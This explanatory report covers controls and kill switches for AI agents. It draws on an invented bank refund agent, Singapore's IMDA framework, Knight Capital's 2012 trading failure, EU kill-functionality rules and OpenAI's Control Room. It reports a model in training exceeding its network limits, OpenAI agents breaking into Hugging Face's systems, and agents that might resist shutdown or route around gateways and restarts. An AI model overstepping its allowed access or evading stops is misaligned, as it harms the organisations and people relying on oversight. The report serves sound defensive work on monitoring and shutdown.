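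This is more useful than one risk rating for the whole agent. But Dayos also put requests for system access in the first group, whose actions it considers fully reversible. The company can withdraw access, but it cannot make someone forget or delete files they have already seen. It audits a sample of these actions every two weeks, so it could discover a mistake rather late. The case study also gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

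### Where Singapore places human checkpoints

Under the second dimension, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users can also add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. If the bank followed this literally, an employee would have to approve every refund and every reply. However, IMDA accepts that this is impractical at scale and describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount, which the bank's €50 threshold fits. A €40 refund is still just as hard to recover, so the bank accepts some small losses in return for having fewer reviewers.

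An approval gate also depends on the person reviewing the request. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much after it has worked well for a while. It recommends short, clear requests that explain the risk, and sometimes a written justification from the reviewer. It also recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action.

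A low rejection rate can be hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers reject 1% of the refunds they see. If 1% are wrong, the reviewers may be catching every mistake. If 5% are wrong, they are missing at least four out of five. The bank would have to recheck a sample of approved refunds to find out which.

If no reviewer is available, IMDA suggests refusing the action by default, which is another case of failing closed. Customers would wait longer for large refunds at night, but an attacker could not bypass human approval by emailing when no reviewer is on duty.

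The third dimension covers technical controls, testing, gradual launches and monitoring. The fourth concerns the people who use the agent or work beside it. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need training, partly because they may lose the skills to do the work themselves. Losing those skills also affects the kill switch, because a manager will be reluctant to stop the refund agent if nobody in the office remembers how to issue a refund by hand.

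The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, follows the structure of NIST's general AI risk framework, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers agents that might acquire resources without permission, copy themselves or resist being shut down in more depth than Singapore's framework does. The refund agent is unlikely to do most of these things, but the risk is another reason to build an out-of-band stop.

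### Controls by archetype

The table below combines NIST's outline with Singapore's framework, though neither contains a similar table. The entries for generative assistants are the least certain because NIST has not yet published 8605B.

| Control | Common, changed or new | Predictive model | Generative assistant | Single agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and inventory entry | Common to all | One entry | One entry | One entry | One entry per agent |
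| Limits on which staff can alter the system | Common to all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity | Changed | For the software that trains and runs the model | For the assistant's software | For the agent, tied to someone responsible | A separate identity for each agent |
| Review of changes | Changed | Data, formula and software libraries | Also prompts and the supplier's model updates | Also tools, permissions and autonomy | Also effects on the other agents |
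| Logging | Changed | Input data, model version and score | Prompts and answers | Also tool calls and their results | Also messages between agents |
| Human review | Changed | A person decides doubtful cases | A person checks a draft before using it | A person approves risky actions | The same, including actions by sub-agents |
| Incident response | Changed | Withdraw the score and reopen decisions | Withdraw the assistant and correct material already in use | Halt the agent, revoke its credentials and repair its changes | Do the same for every agent involved |
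| Tool scope | New for agents | No tools | No tools that change records | Limits on tools, data, amounts and destinations | Separate limits for each agent |
| Limits on communication between agents | New for groups | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fixed message formats and little shared memory |

Most of the rows are modified versions of controls the bank already has, which supports the regulators' view that agents do not need an entirely separate system of risk management. But the changes are substantial. For example, a log of only the refund agent's inputs and final messages would satisfy a checklist item requiring a log, but would omit every payment.

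### Systems that belong to more than one type

Real systems do not always stay in one column of the table. The refund agent might call a predictive model to estimate fraud risk before it pays. An assistant that drafts replies for employees might be given a tool to send them. The labels can also be unclear from the start. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes an enterprise copilot as one of NIST's examples of an agent, yet companies also use "copilot" for assistants that mostly make suggestions. In another of IMDA's case studies, Bank of Singapore uses several agents to examine customers' financial documents, but the agents only produce a draft memo for employees to check.

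NIST partly answers the objection by allowing organisations to use several overlays together. The fraud model would get the predictive controls and the refund agent would get the agent controls. This could still miss a problem in how the two systems are connected. Suppose validators approved the fraud model to help investigators decide which cases to read first, but the refund agent now pays whenever the fraud score is below 30. The agent is then using the score to release money without an investigator. Each system may pass its own checks even though nobody approved this use of the score.

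The assistant that gains a tool was labeled correctly at first, but the bank would need to reclassify it before anyone turned on the sending tool. IMDA's advice to treat tool changes as a possible trigger for review would help if the team adding the tool knew about it.

### Levels of autonomy

One alternative is to classify an agent by how much it does without a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, named after the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. With the same model and the same tools, the refund agent could work at any of the five levels:

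1. Operator: an employee handles the refund and asks the agent for help, for example to find the order.
2. Collaborator: the employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the employee for advice along the way.
4. Approver: the agent works by itself but needs the employee's consent for certain actions.
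5. Observer: the employee only watches.

This adds information that the label "single agent" leaves out, and it also affects how a person can override the agent. Feng and colleagues explain that at level 3 the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take direct control. If the bank wants employees to take over difficult cases, it should choose level 2 or add a takeover function to a higher level.

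The levels work less well for an agent that serves customers, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that is the customer who emails about a broken kettle, and the bank does not want customers approving their own refunds. The bank would have to base the level on the role of the employee who supervises the agent.

An agent's autonomy is also a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly without supervision but can only use a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can affect very little else. An agent that asks before each step may be more dangerous if it can delete a database and its supervisor approves requests without reading them. IMDA similarly separates autonomy from what it calls action-space, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow.

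Some companies already use levels to decide how much review a system needs. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, assigns agents one of five levels of agency based on their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle get an impact assessment. MSD is building software to enforce its rules while agents run, and will not allow agents at the highest levels until that software is in place. MSD's levels are broader than those of Feng and colleagues and probably more useful for approving a system, but two agents could be at the same level for different reasons.

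### Several dimensions

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) prefer to track a system's decision authority, process autonomy and accountability separately rather than place the system in one category. Each of these dimensions can shift between people and the AI system over time, and an organisation can review its controls as the system approaches a threshold.

Suppose the bank's employees approve refunds above €50. At first they read each case carefully and reject 4%. Six months later they spend three seconds on each and reject almost none. The system is still a single agent at the approver level, but much of the authority to decide has moved from the employees to the agent. The bank could detect this shift if it recorded both the formal rule and what employees actually do, instead of relying on a label assigned at launch.

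The bank can count how many refunds go through without review, but accountability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Two managers could easily disagree about how far it has shifted. Someone must also choose the thresholds, which brings back some of the old categories in a more flexible form.

Levels and dimensions work better as additions to the list of types than as replacements for it. Knowing the type helps the bank quickly identify controls it would otherwise miss, such as a spending limit on an agent's payment tool. The level of autonomy helps it decide where employees need to intervene, and the dimensions give it a reason to review the system again after launch. All of this can fit in a simple inventory entry. The entry for the refund agent could read: single agent; reads outside email; pays up to €100 to the card on the order; employee approval above €50; new review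 if its tools or limits change, or if reviewers stop rejecting anything.

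## Knight Capital and the trading kill switch

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker in Jersey City, traded by mistake for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. The mistake cost Knight more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules, so it would hardly count as AI under any of these classifications. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

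### An incomplete installation

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

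Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the yes/no flag that had switched Power Peg on. An updated server would therefore run the new function when it received a flagged order, but a server that still had only the old code would run Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

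Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

### The 45 minutes

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of employees before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. A separate batch of early orders had triggered the emails, which named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

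When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Senior employees saw a large position building up at the open in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so employees could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

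The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so further customer orders activated it there too.

When the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, made up of shares it had bought and did not want, and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, where it had sold more shares than it owned. The eventual loss on these positions averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

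The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Its parent company combined with another trading firm the following July. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million settlement was the first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### The limits Knight should have had

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders outside reasonable price or size limits and orders that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief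 executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

The rule relies on blocking bad orders and does not mention a kill switch. In Knight's case, blocking could have worked much faster than a person. At an even rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit in the first second. The real rate was probably uneven, but an automatic block would still have saved most of the money. Another of Knight's trading groups had a similar control, which automatically shut down strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

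Knight's compliance department had also led a review of the firm's controls, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally kept using test data. Knight changed that desk's system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A bank could make the same mistake with the refund agent by confirming that every existing control works without looking for missing ones.

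The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they kept looking for the cause while the losses grew.

### The EU's kill functionality

Since January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Otherwise they could not cancel only one program's orders.

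ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures suited to its systems instead of a single kill switch. One decision by the firm must still be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once.

Each firm writes its own policy on using the kill functionality, and the regulation does not reserve the decision for a particular job title. Compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to it or contact with someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once the program reaches that limit, it shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a limit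 might have stopped Power Peg before anyone had identified it.

Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Cancelling orders also does not stop the program that sends them. If Knight had cancelled its waiting orders but left its router, SMARS, running, SMARS would have sent more. The EU regulation therefore separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the remaining orders and positions without disrupting the market.

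The same regulation requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that traders should not be able to override these limits themselves, or get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The refund agent could similarly split a €4,000 refund into forty refunds of €100, which is another reason for an hourly cap.

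### Testing the stop

Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, it must test in an environment separate from live trading that it can switch the algorithm off if necessary in stressed markets. It must also set cautious limits on how much the algorithm can trade when it first goes live.

Every year the firm must review its algorithms and controls, including the kill functionality, and check that they can withstand heavy trading. The tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The risk team writes a report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) examine it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test its shutdown and recovery arrangements every year.

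Doubling the recent peak is a sensible minimum, but a malfunctioning program might far exceed it. Knight's monitoring screen failed just when employees needed it, because the fault itself caused the heavy trading. For the refund agent, a useful test would be to order a stop while the agent is issuing refunds as fast as the payment system allows.

ESMA's 2026 briefing adds that firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The briefing is not binding and does not amend the regulation. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, an entry in a legal database, lists the January 2018 version of the article as applicable, with no known changes.

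The US SEC proposed a small change to Rule 15c3-5 in June 2026. The change follows from its main proposal to repeal Rule 611, which requires procedures to prevent trades at worse prices than those quoted elsewhere (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements*, 2026). The 2011 text of Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of an exchange, so the change would probably leave the main limits untouched.

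### Why fixed rules still needed a stop

SMARS could commit Knight's money thousands of times a minute, so it needed a kill switch even though it did not learn from data or reason about its task.

EU trading rules make much the same distinction. ESMA defines a trading algorithm as computerised instructions that determine at least one parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity. A program that splits up large orders counts, so the rules would almost certainly cover SMARS today. Software that only alerts a trader to an investment opportunity does not count, provided no algorithm then carries out the trade. A program that sets the price is covered even if a trader approves the order. ESMA notes that neither the regulation nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI, so a program must meet the same requirements whether it uses machine learning or a few fixed rules.

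By the same reasoning, the invented bank would need a way to halt payments if it connected its credit-scoring model to software that paid out approved loans within seconds, even though the model's formula had not changed. "Agent" is still a useful label, because agents usually have the power to act, unlike most predictive models. But a bank that required kill switches only for agents would miss an old script that issued refunds according to fixed rules.

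A working kill switch limits the damage from faults that nobody has predicted, including mistakes made during a repair. The SEC thought a second technician could have caught Knight's careless installation, but that check would have dealt with only one possible cause of failure.

The kind of model still affects how well a stop works. Knight could have detected its fault by comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. A wrongful €40 refund looks the same as a legitimate one in the payment system, so it is harder for an automatic monitor to detect. Diagnosis is also harder, because a bank cannot work out a language model's behaviour by reading its code. Knight's engineers could read their code and still made the problem worse, so a bank has even more reason to stop the agent before investigating.

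Some risks do not depend on a system's power to act. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that the EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but not AI-based trading. A kill switch would do little for an applicant the scoring model had already wrongly rejected.

### No single place to cancel everything

A kill switch is unusually easy to add to a trading system. SMARS sent one kind of message, an order to buy or sell, to a limited set of venues. A firm can cancel an order that has not yet traded by sending another standard message. It can therefore build its limits and its kill switch into the gateway that its orders pass through.

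A general agent may send emails, edit files, make payments and start other programs, each through a different service. These services have no shared cancel message, and some actions have no cancel message at all. Even the refund agent, which has only a few tools, would leave the bank with several jobs:

| Where the agent acts (invented) | What the bank does to stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
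| Payment system | Revoke the agent's credential and hold any refunds still waiting | Refunds already paid |
| Order database | Withdraw write access | Wrong or half-finished records |
| Email | Block the account and clear its queue | Messages customers have received |

If all three services accepted requests only through one gateway, the bank could block new actions there. It would still have to handle the waiting refunds and queued emails separately. The gateway also couldn't block actions that bypassed it, and an agent with a web browser or a command line might have many ways around it, some unknown to the bank.

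ESMA's requirement that one decision be enough to trigger a stop is easier to apply to AI agents than the trading kill switch is. The bank could give one manager the authority to stop the refund agent, and set up its systems so that this decision disables the agent's payment credential, database access and email account and stops the program that runs it. Another option is to cut the agent off from its model, as OpenAI does with its Control Room, so that the agent cannot choose new actions.

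## OpenAI's Control Room: stopping an agent by cutting off its model

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exceeded its network access limits. A monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes after that. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the run then continued for about two and a half hours.

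OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but someone eventually shut it down by hand. NDTV quotes OpenAI's explanation that the missing stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Employees who know that serious alerts stop a run automatically could reasonably assume that a run still going has no serious problem. The failure of the automatic stop may therefore have delayed the manual shutdown.

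On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks the models running in its research infrastructure and can stop them within 35 seconds of an order. The announcement cites the September incident as a problem that the monitor caught. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* points out that the announcement does not explicitly link the new system to the failed stop, though the staff plainly lacked a single, reliable way to end any run that day.

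Control Room covers only research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the infrastructure serving OpenAI's customers is more centralised and already had its own systems for taking a model out of service.

### From registration to refusal

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. OpenAI does this on inference engines, each of which runs a model on specialised chips. A research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, has its own code that requests output from the engines. When the job involves an agent, this code does roughly what the harness does for the refund agent.

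ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns a job ID.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, its code sends the job ID to an inference engine along with the request.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model produces its output.
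5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the job ID as stopped.
6. The job's code is still running and sends another request. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

This is an out-of-band stop, and it doesn't depend on the job's code either. The code can keep sending requests, but it will get no response.

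A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI requires one for any research job that uses a model as an agent. According to the listing on OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, its guidelines for frontier training (training its most capable models) cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of earlier incidents. The invented bank could apply the same idea by giving a job ID only to agents with an approved entry in its inventory. An agent that a team had set up without telling anyone would then get no output from the model, so the bank would discover it on the first day.

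Control Room also fails closed, so the engines refuse all requests while the service is unavailable. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that other research would follow within days. An attacker therefore could not keep an agent running by knocking out Control Room, because the outage would halt the research. An ordinary fault could halt it too, but a laboratory can usually tolerate an interrupted experiment more easily than a bank can tolerate a halt to refunds.

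### Why the check sits next to the model

OpenAI puts the stop check where research jobs connect to the inference engines, rather than in the code of each job. Researchers write and run the job code, teams organise it in different ways, and it changes often, so somebody could easily disable a stop function there by accident while fixing something else. Jobs reach the inference engines through far fewer code paths, which OpenAI keeps more uniform, so the check still works when an experiment's own code is full of bugs.

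The job ID is needed because a single job may use several models on different engines, and a single engine may serve several jobs. Shutting down an engine would interrupt other researchers' work, and the job that caused the problem might continue on other engines. With the ID, every engine can refuse that job and keep serving the rest.

Control Room can cut off a model only if the model runs through it. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system. This is sensible because many people at the company know how to start a model.

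The 35 seconds come from caching, which means keeping a recent answer for a short time so that software does not have to fetch it again. OpenAI caches permissions because there are so many requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine keeps each permission for 30 seconds. If it receives permission at noon and someone orders a stop one second later, the engine may keep serving the job for another 29 seconds before it checks again. If the order comes just before the permission expires, the job stops almost immediately. The delay therefore varies, up to a maximum of 35 seconds in OpenAI's system. Okta's access tokens cause the same kind of delay.

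OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. It could make every engine check with Control Room on every request, but that would bring back the traffic problem. It could also send each stop order directly to every engine, but would then need to confirm that each one had received it.

The bank would not have this difficulty. The refund agent needs about five model outputs per refund (four tool calls and a closing message), or 43,200 a day, which is one every two seconds. A modest server could check each of them afresh. But an outside supplier runs the model, so the bank would have to send the agent's requests through its own gateway and put the check there. Otherwise it would depend on the supplier to cut the agent off, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that when AI comes inside business software, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's head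 of technology has the authority to shut it off.

### From 70 tool calls to 18,000

The table shows how many tool calls a hypothetical agent would make in each of the times from September and in Control Room's maximum time. The agent makes two calls a second, about five times the pace of the refund agent.

| Stage | Time | Tool calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the first breach to the alert | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
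| From the alert to the manual shutdown | 2.5 hours | 18,000 |
| From a stop order to the last model output, with Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 70 |

The drop from 18,000 calls to 70 is impressive but slightly misleading, because most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone had decided to stop the run, while the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes the same distinction. Control Room shortens the stop delay, but not the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do about it.

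If the monitor had sent Control Room a stop order at the same moment as its alert, the invented agent would have made 1,870 calls in all, 96% of them before the alert. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the decision had been left to staff and they had used the full 30 minutes, the total would have risen to 5,470 calls. Control Room's delay would account for just over 1% of those, so eliminating it would make very little difference.

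The number of calls is a crude measure of harm, since one call that sends an unrecoverable payment could do more damage than 18,000 calls that are mostly harmless searches. An organisation can still use the proportions to decide where to focus its effort. A bank whose kill switch works in 35 seconds gains more from cutting its detection time from 15 minutes to 10 than from making the switch instantaneous.

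Faster detection takes a lot of extra computing power, though. OpenAI now runs a monitor on all its reinforcement-learning jobs with frontier models. In these jobs, a model learns from the results of its attempts, and the monitor, a separate model, reviews everything the model in training does. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, and that this takes 20% extra computing power.

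Monitors also make mistakes. When OpenAI looked for other cases like the one in September, it found some that its monitoring had not rated as severely as it expected. This matters for Control Room because the monitoring system decides whether to order a stop based partly on severity. A serious case with a mild rating would go to a person, or to nobody, and the run would continue. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, made a similar point about kill switches in general when he said "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it," as quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

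The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. CIOL reports that the company has published no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions, and no counts of the jobs it has stopped or the false alarms that led to a stop. An outside tester would want to order a stop during peak traffic, with one job spread over many engines, and then check whether the job could register again under a new ID. The number of false alarms would be just as useful, because researchers who lose a week's training to a mistaken alert will soon ask for a higher threshold.

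### What survives the stop

OpenAI says that once the 35 seconds are over, "further progress is no longer possible". The model can't produce any more output after that, but the job's code is still running, and anything the model started earlier may continue.

Suppose the refund agent sends the payment system a batch of 500 refunds of €40 in one tool call, and the system pays one a second. After 100 refunds, an employee notices something wrong and cuts the agent off from its model. The other 400 refunds, worth €16,000, will still go out, because the payment system doesn't need the model to pay them. To stop them, somebody has to cancel the batch in the payment system. Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical payment, and warns that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

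A script that an agent has written and started can also keep running without the agent. Withholding model output therefore stops an agent that needs it before every action much faster than one that planned its work well ahead and handed it to ordinary software.

Completed actions survive the stop too, just as a trading firm that cancels its waiting orders still owns the shares it has already bought.

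A stop order applies to one job ID, on every engine and for every model that the job uses. If agents in separate jobs have been working together, stopping one job leaves the others running until somebody stops them too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI took a much broader step and paused frontier-model inference for a whole class of research runs, including those that could execute code. The pause took longer to lift and delayed research considerably, but OpenAI could impose it without first working out which agents were involved.

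### Other places to stop an agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on agents in August 2026. The guidance tells organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that an organisation may also need to restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the infrastructure running its model.

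The table applies the main options to the refund agent.

| What the bank cuts off | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New choices by the agent | The harness, programs already started, refunds already queued |
| The agent's process | The harness and its new tool calls | Separate programs the agent started, a copy that restarts automatically |
| The gateway | Requests that pass through it | The process itself, work on local files, any connection that avoids the gateway |
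| Credentials | New sign-ins | Existing tokens until they expire, anything that needs no sign-in |
| The network | Contact with outside systems | Programs on the same machine, instructions other services have already received |
| One tool | One kind of action | Everything else the agent can do |

The first thing engineers often try is ending the agent's process, but the agent may be running again within seconds. Companies commonly set up important software to restart automatically if it crashes, and this setup restarts it after an emergency stop too.

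CrowdStrike, a US security company, launched a product in November 2026 that takes this into account. Its AI Kill Switch lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network, and it records each step. It is unclear how the product stops a running agent. Cybernews, drawing on the press release, says that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs. DQ Channels is more specific, reporting that the software currently stops execution at the gateway and that termination on the machine itself is planned next. Customers should check which version they are buying, because an agent stopped only at the gateway might still be able to delete files on the machine where it runs. The block on relaunching applies to a chosen machine or group of machines, so that choice matters if the agent can start elsewhere.

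Revoking credentials is attractive to a bank because it protects the money directly. It works best when each agent has its own identity, as IMDA recommends. If the refund agent shares a login with the software that sends delivery notices, revoking the login stops both, and an employee who knows this may hesitate to do it. A security executive interviewed by IT Brew also suggests credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent eventually stops working if nobody renews its access. Expiry takes longer to stop an agent, but it doesn't require an alert or a decision.

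Cutting the network has the widest effect. If the supplier hosts the model, the agent loses the model and everything else it reaches over the network, and can make no new choices. But if the model runs on the same machine as the agent, the two can keep working together offline. This is one reason to follow the NCSC's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, to separate agents, their supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible. The NCSC also recommends denying network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. A bank that already does this has a short list of connections to cut in an emergency, when it might otherwise have to find them first.

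DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants organisations setting the boundaries of an agent's sandbox to consider everything the agent could reach or influence, including networks, computing power, credentials and data. The bank can also use this list to plan how to stop the agent, since it might have to cut off or check each item.

Disabling one tool is the least disruptive option. If the refund tool malfunctions, the bank can switch it off and let the agent continue to answer questions about deliveries. But the agent may then try to satisfy the customer another way, such as promising by email that the money is on its way, and the bank might have to honour that promise.

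At the other extreme, some people propose cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls this "at best a weak backstop" in the United States. It cites legal obstacles and two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power.

These methods overlap, and an organisation can use several at once. For the refund agent, the bank should probably revoke the payment credential and cancel queued refunds first, because those steps stop the losses. It can then cut off the model and end the process, which is slightly less urgent.

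### Should a kill switch be the last resort?

On 23 November 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, published a blog post against relying on kill switches. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his comparison with a car, whose ordinary brakes, steering and suspension keep people safe while the emergency brake is "there as a last resort". He argues that companies should design systems to keep outcomes under control whatever the model does. Like IMDA, he would give an agent no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also wants developers to stress-test these limits and monitor their models continuously.

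Garman has a commercial interest in this view. About a week later, AWS announced new products for governing agents, including one that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports. The arithmetic above still supports him. By the time an alert arrives after 15 minutes, the hypothetical agent has made 1,800 calls, which a kill switch cannot undo.

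Shutting down a model could also disrupt critical services that depend on it, according to IT Brew. A bank that cut off one supplier's language model everywhere might lose its refund agent, its fraud investigators' assistant and its call-centre software at once. Even a narrow stop can leave a task half done. In ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, Check Point, another security company, gives the examples of a software migration, a customer's request and a report. It warns that users will look for ways around safety measures that interrupt work too readily.

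Check Point would rather steer most agents than stop them. Its method compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguards. These results are encouraging at most, because Check Point sells security software and the tests took place in a research setting. Steering depends on the agent basically working on the right task. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, Check Point wants an immediate automatic stop, because no person could react in time.

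The reply to Garman is that preventive limits also fail. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research jobs after the July break-in, but in September a model still went beyond its network limits. OpenAI has more money and expertise for this work than almost any bank. In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), Garman himself compares models to water that finds any crack in a foundation. If that is right, a company should expect to miss some gaps in its limits and will need a way to cut off the model.

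*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces kill switches to emergency shutdown systems in places such as refineries and chemical works. For decades, operators there have considered these systems necessary for running a plant, even though they don't use them for day-to-day control. The guide's definition of a kill switch requires only a belief that a process is contributing to a harmful event, which is realistic because whoever orders the stop will rarely be certain.

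"Last resort" is good advice about where to put most of the engineering effort, but worse for an employee looking at an alert, who may think they must rule out every other explanation before stopping anything. In September, a run continued for hours while people were unsure.

The more a stop costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose the refund agent's monitor raises an alert, and the bank can pause refunds for half an hour to investigate. If the pause delays 180 refunds, and each delay costs €1 in staff time and annoyed customers, the pause costs €180. If the alert is genuine and all 180 refunds would have been wrongful, not pausing costs 180 × €40, or €7,200. The pause is therefore worth it if more than one in forty such alerts is genuine. Cutting off the supplier's model across the whole bank would cost far more and need much stronger evidence.

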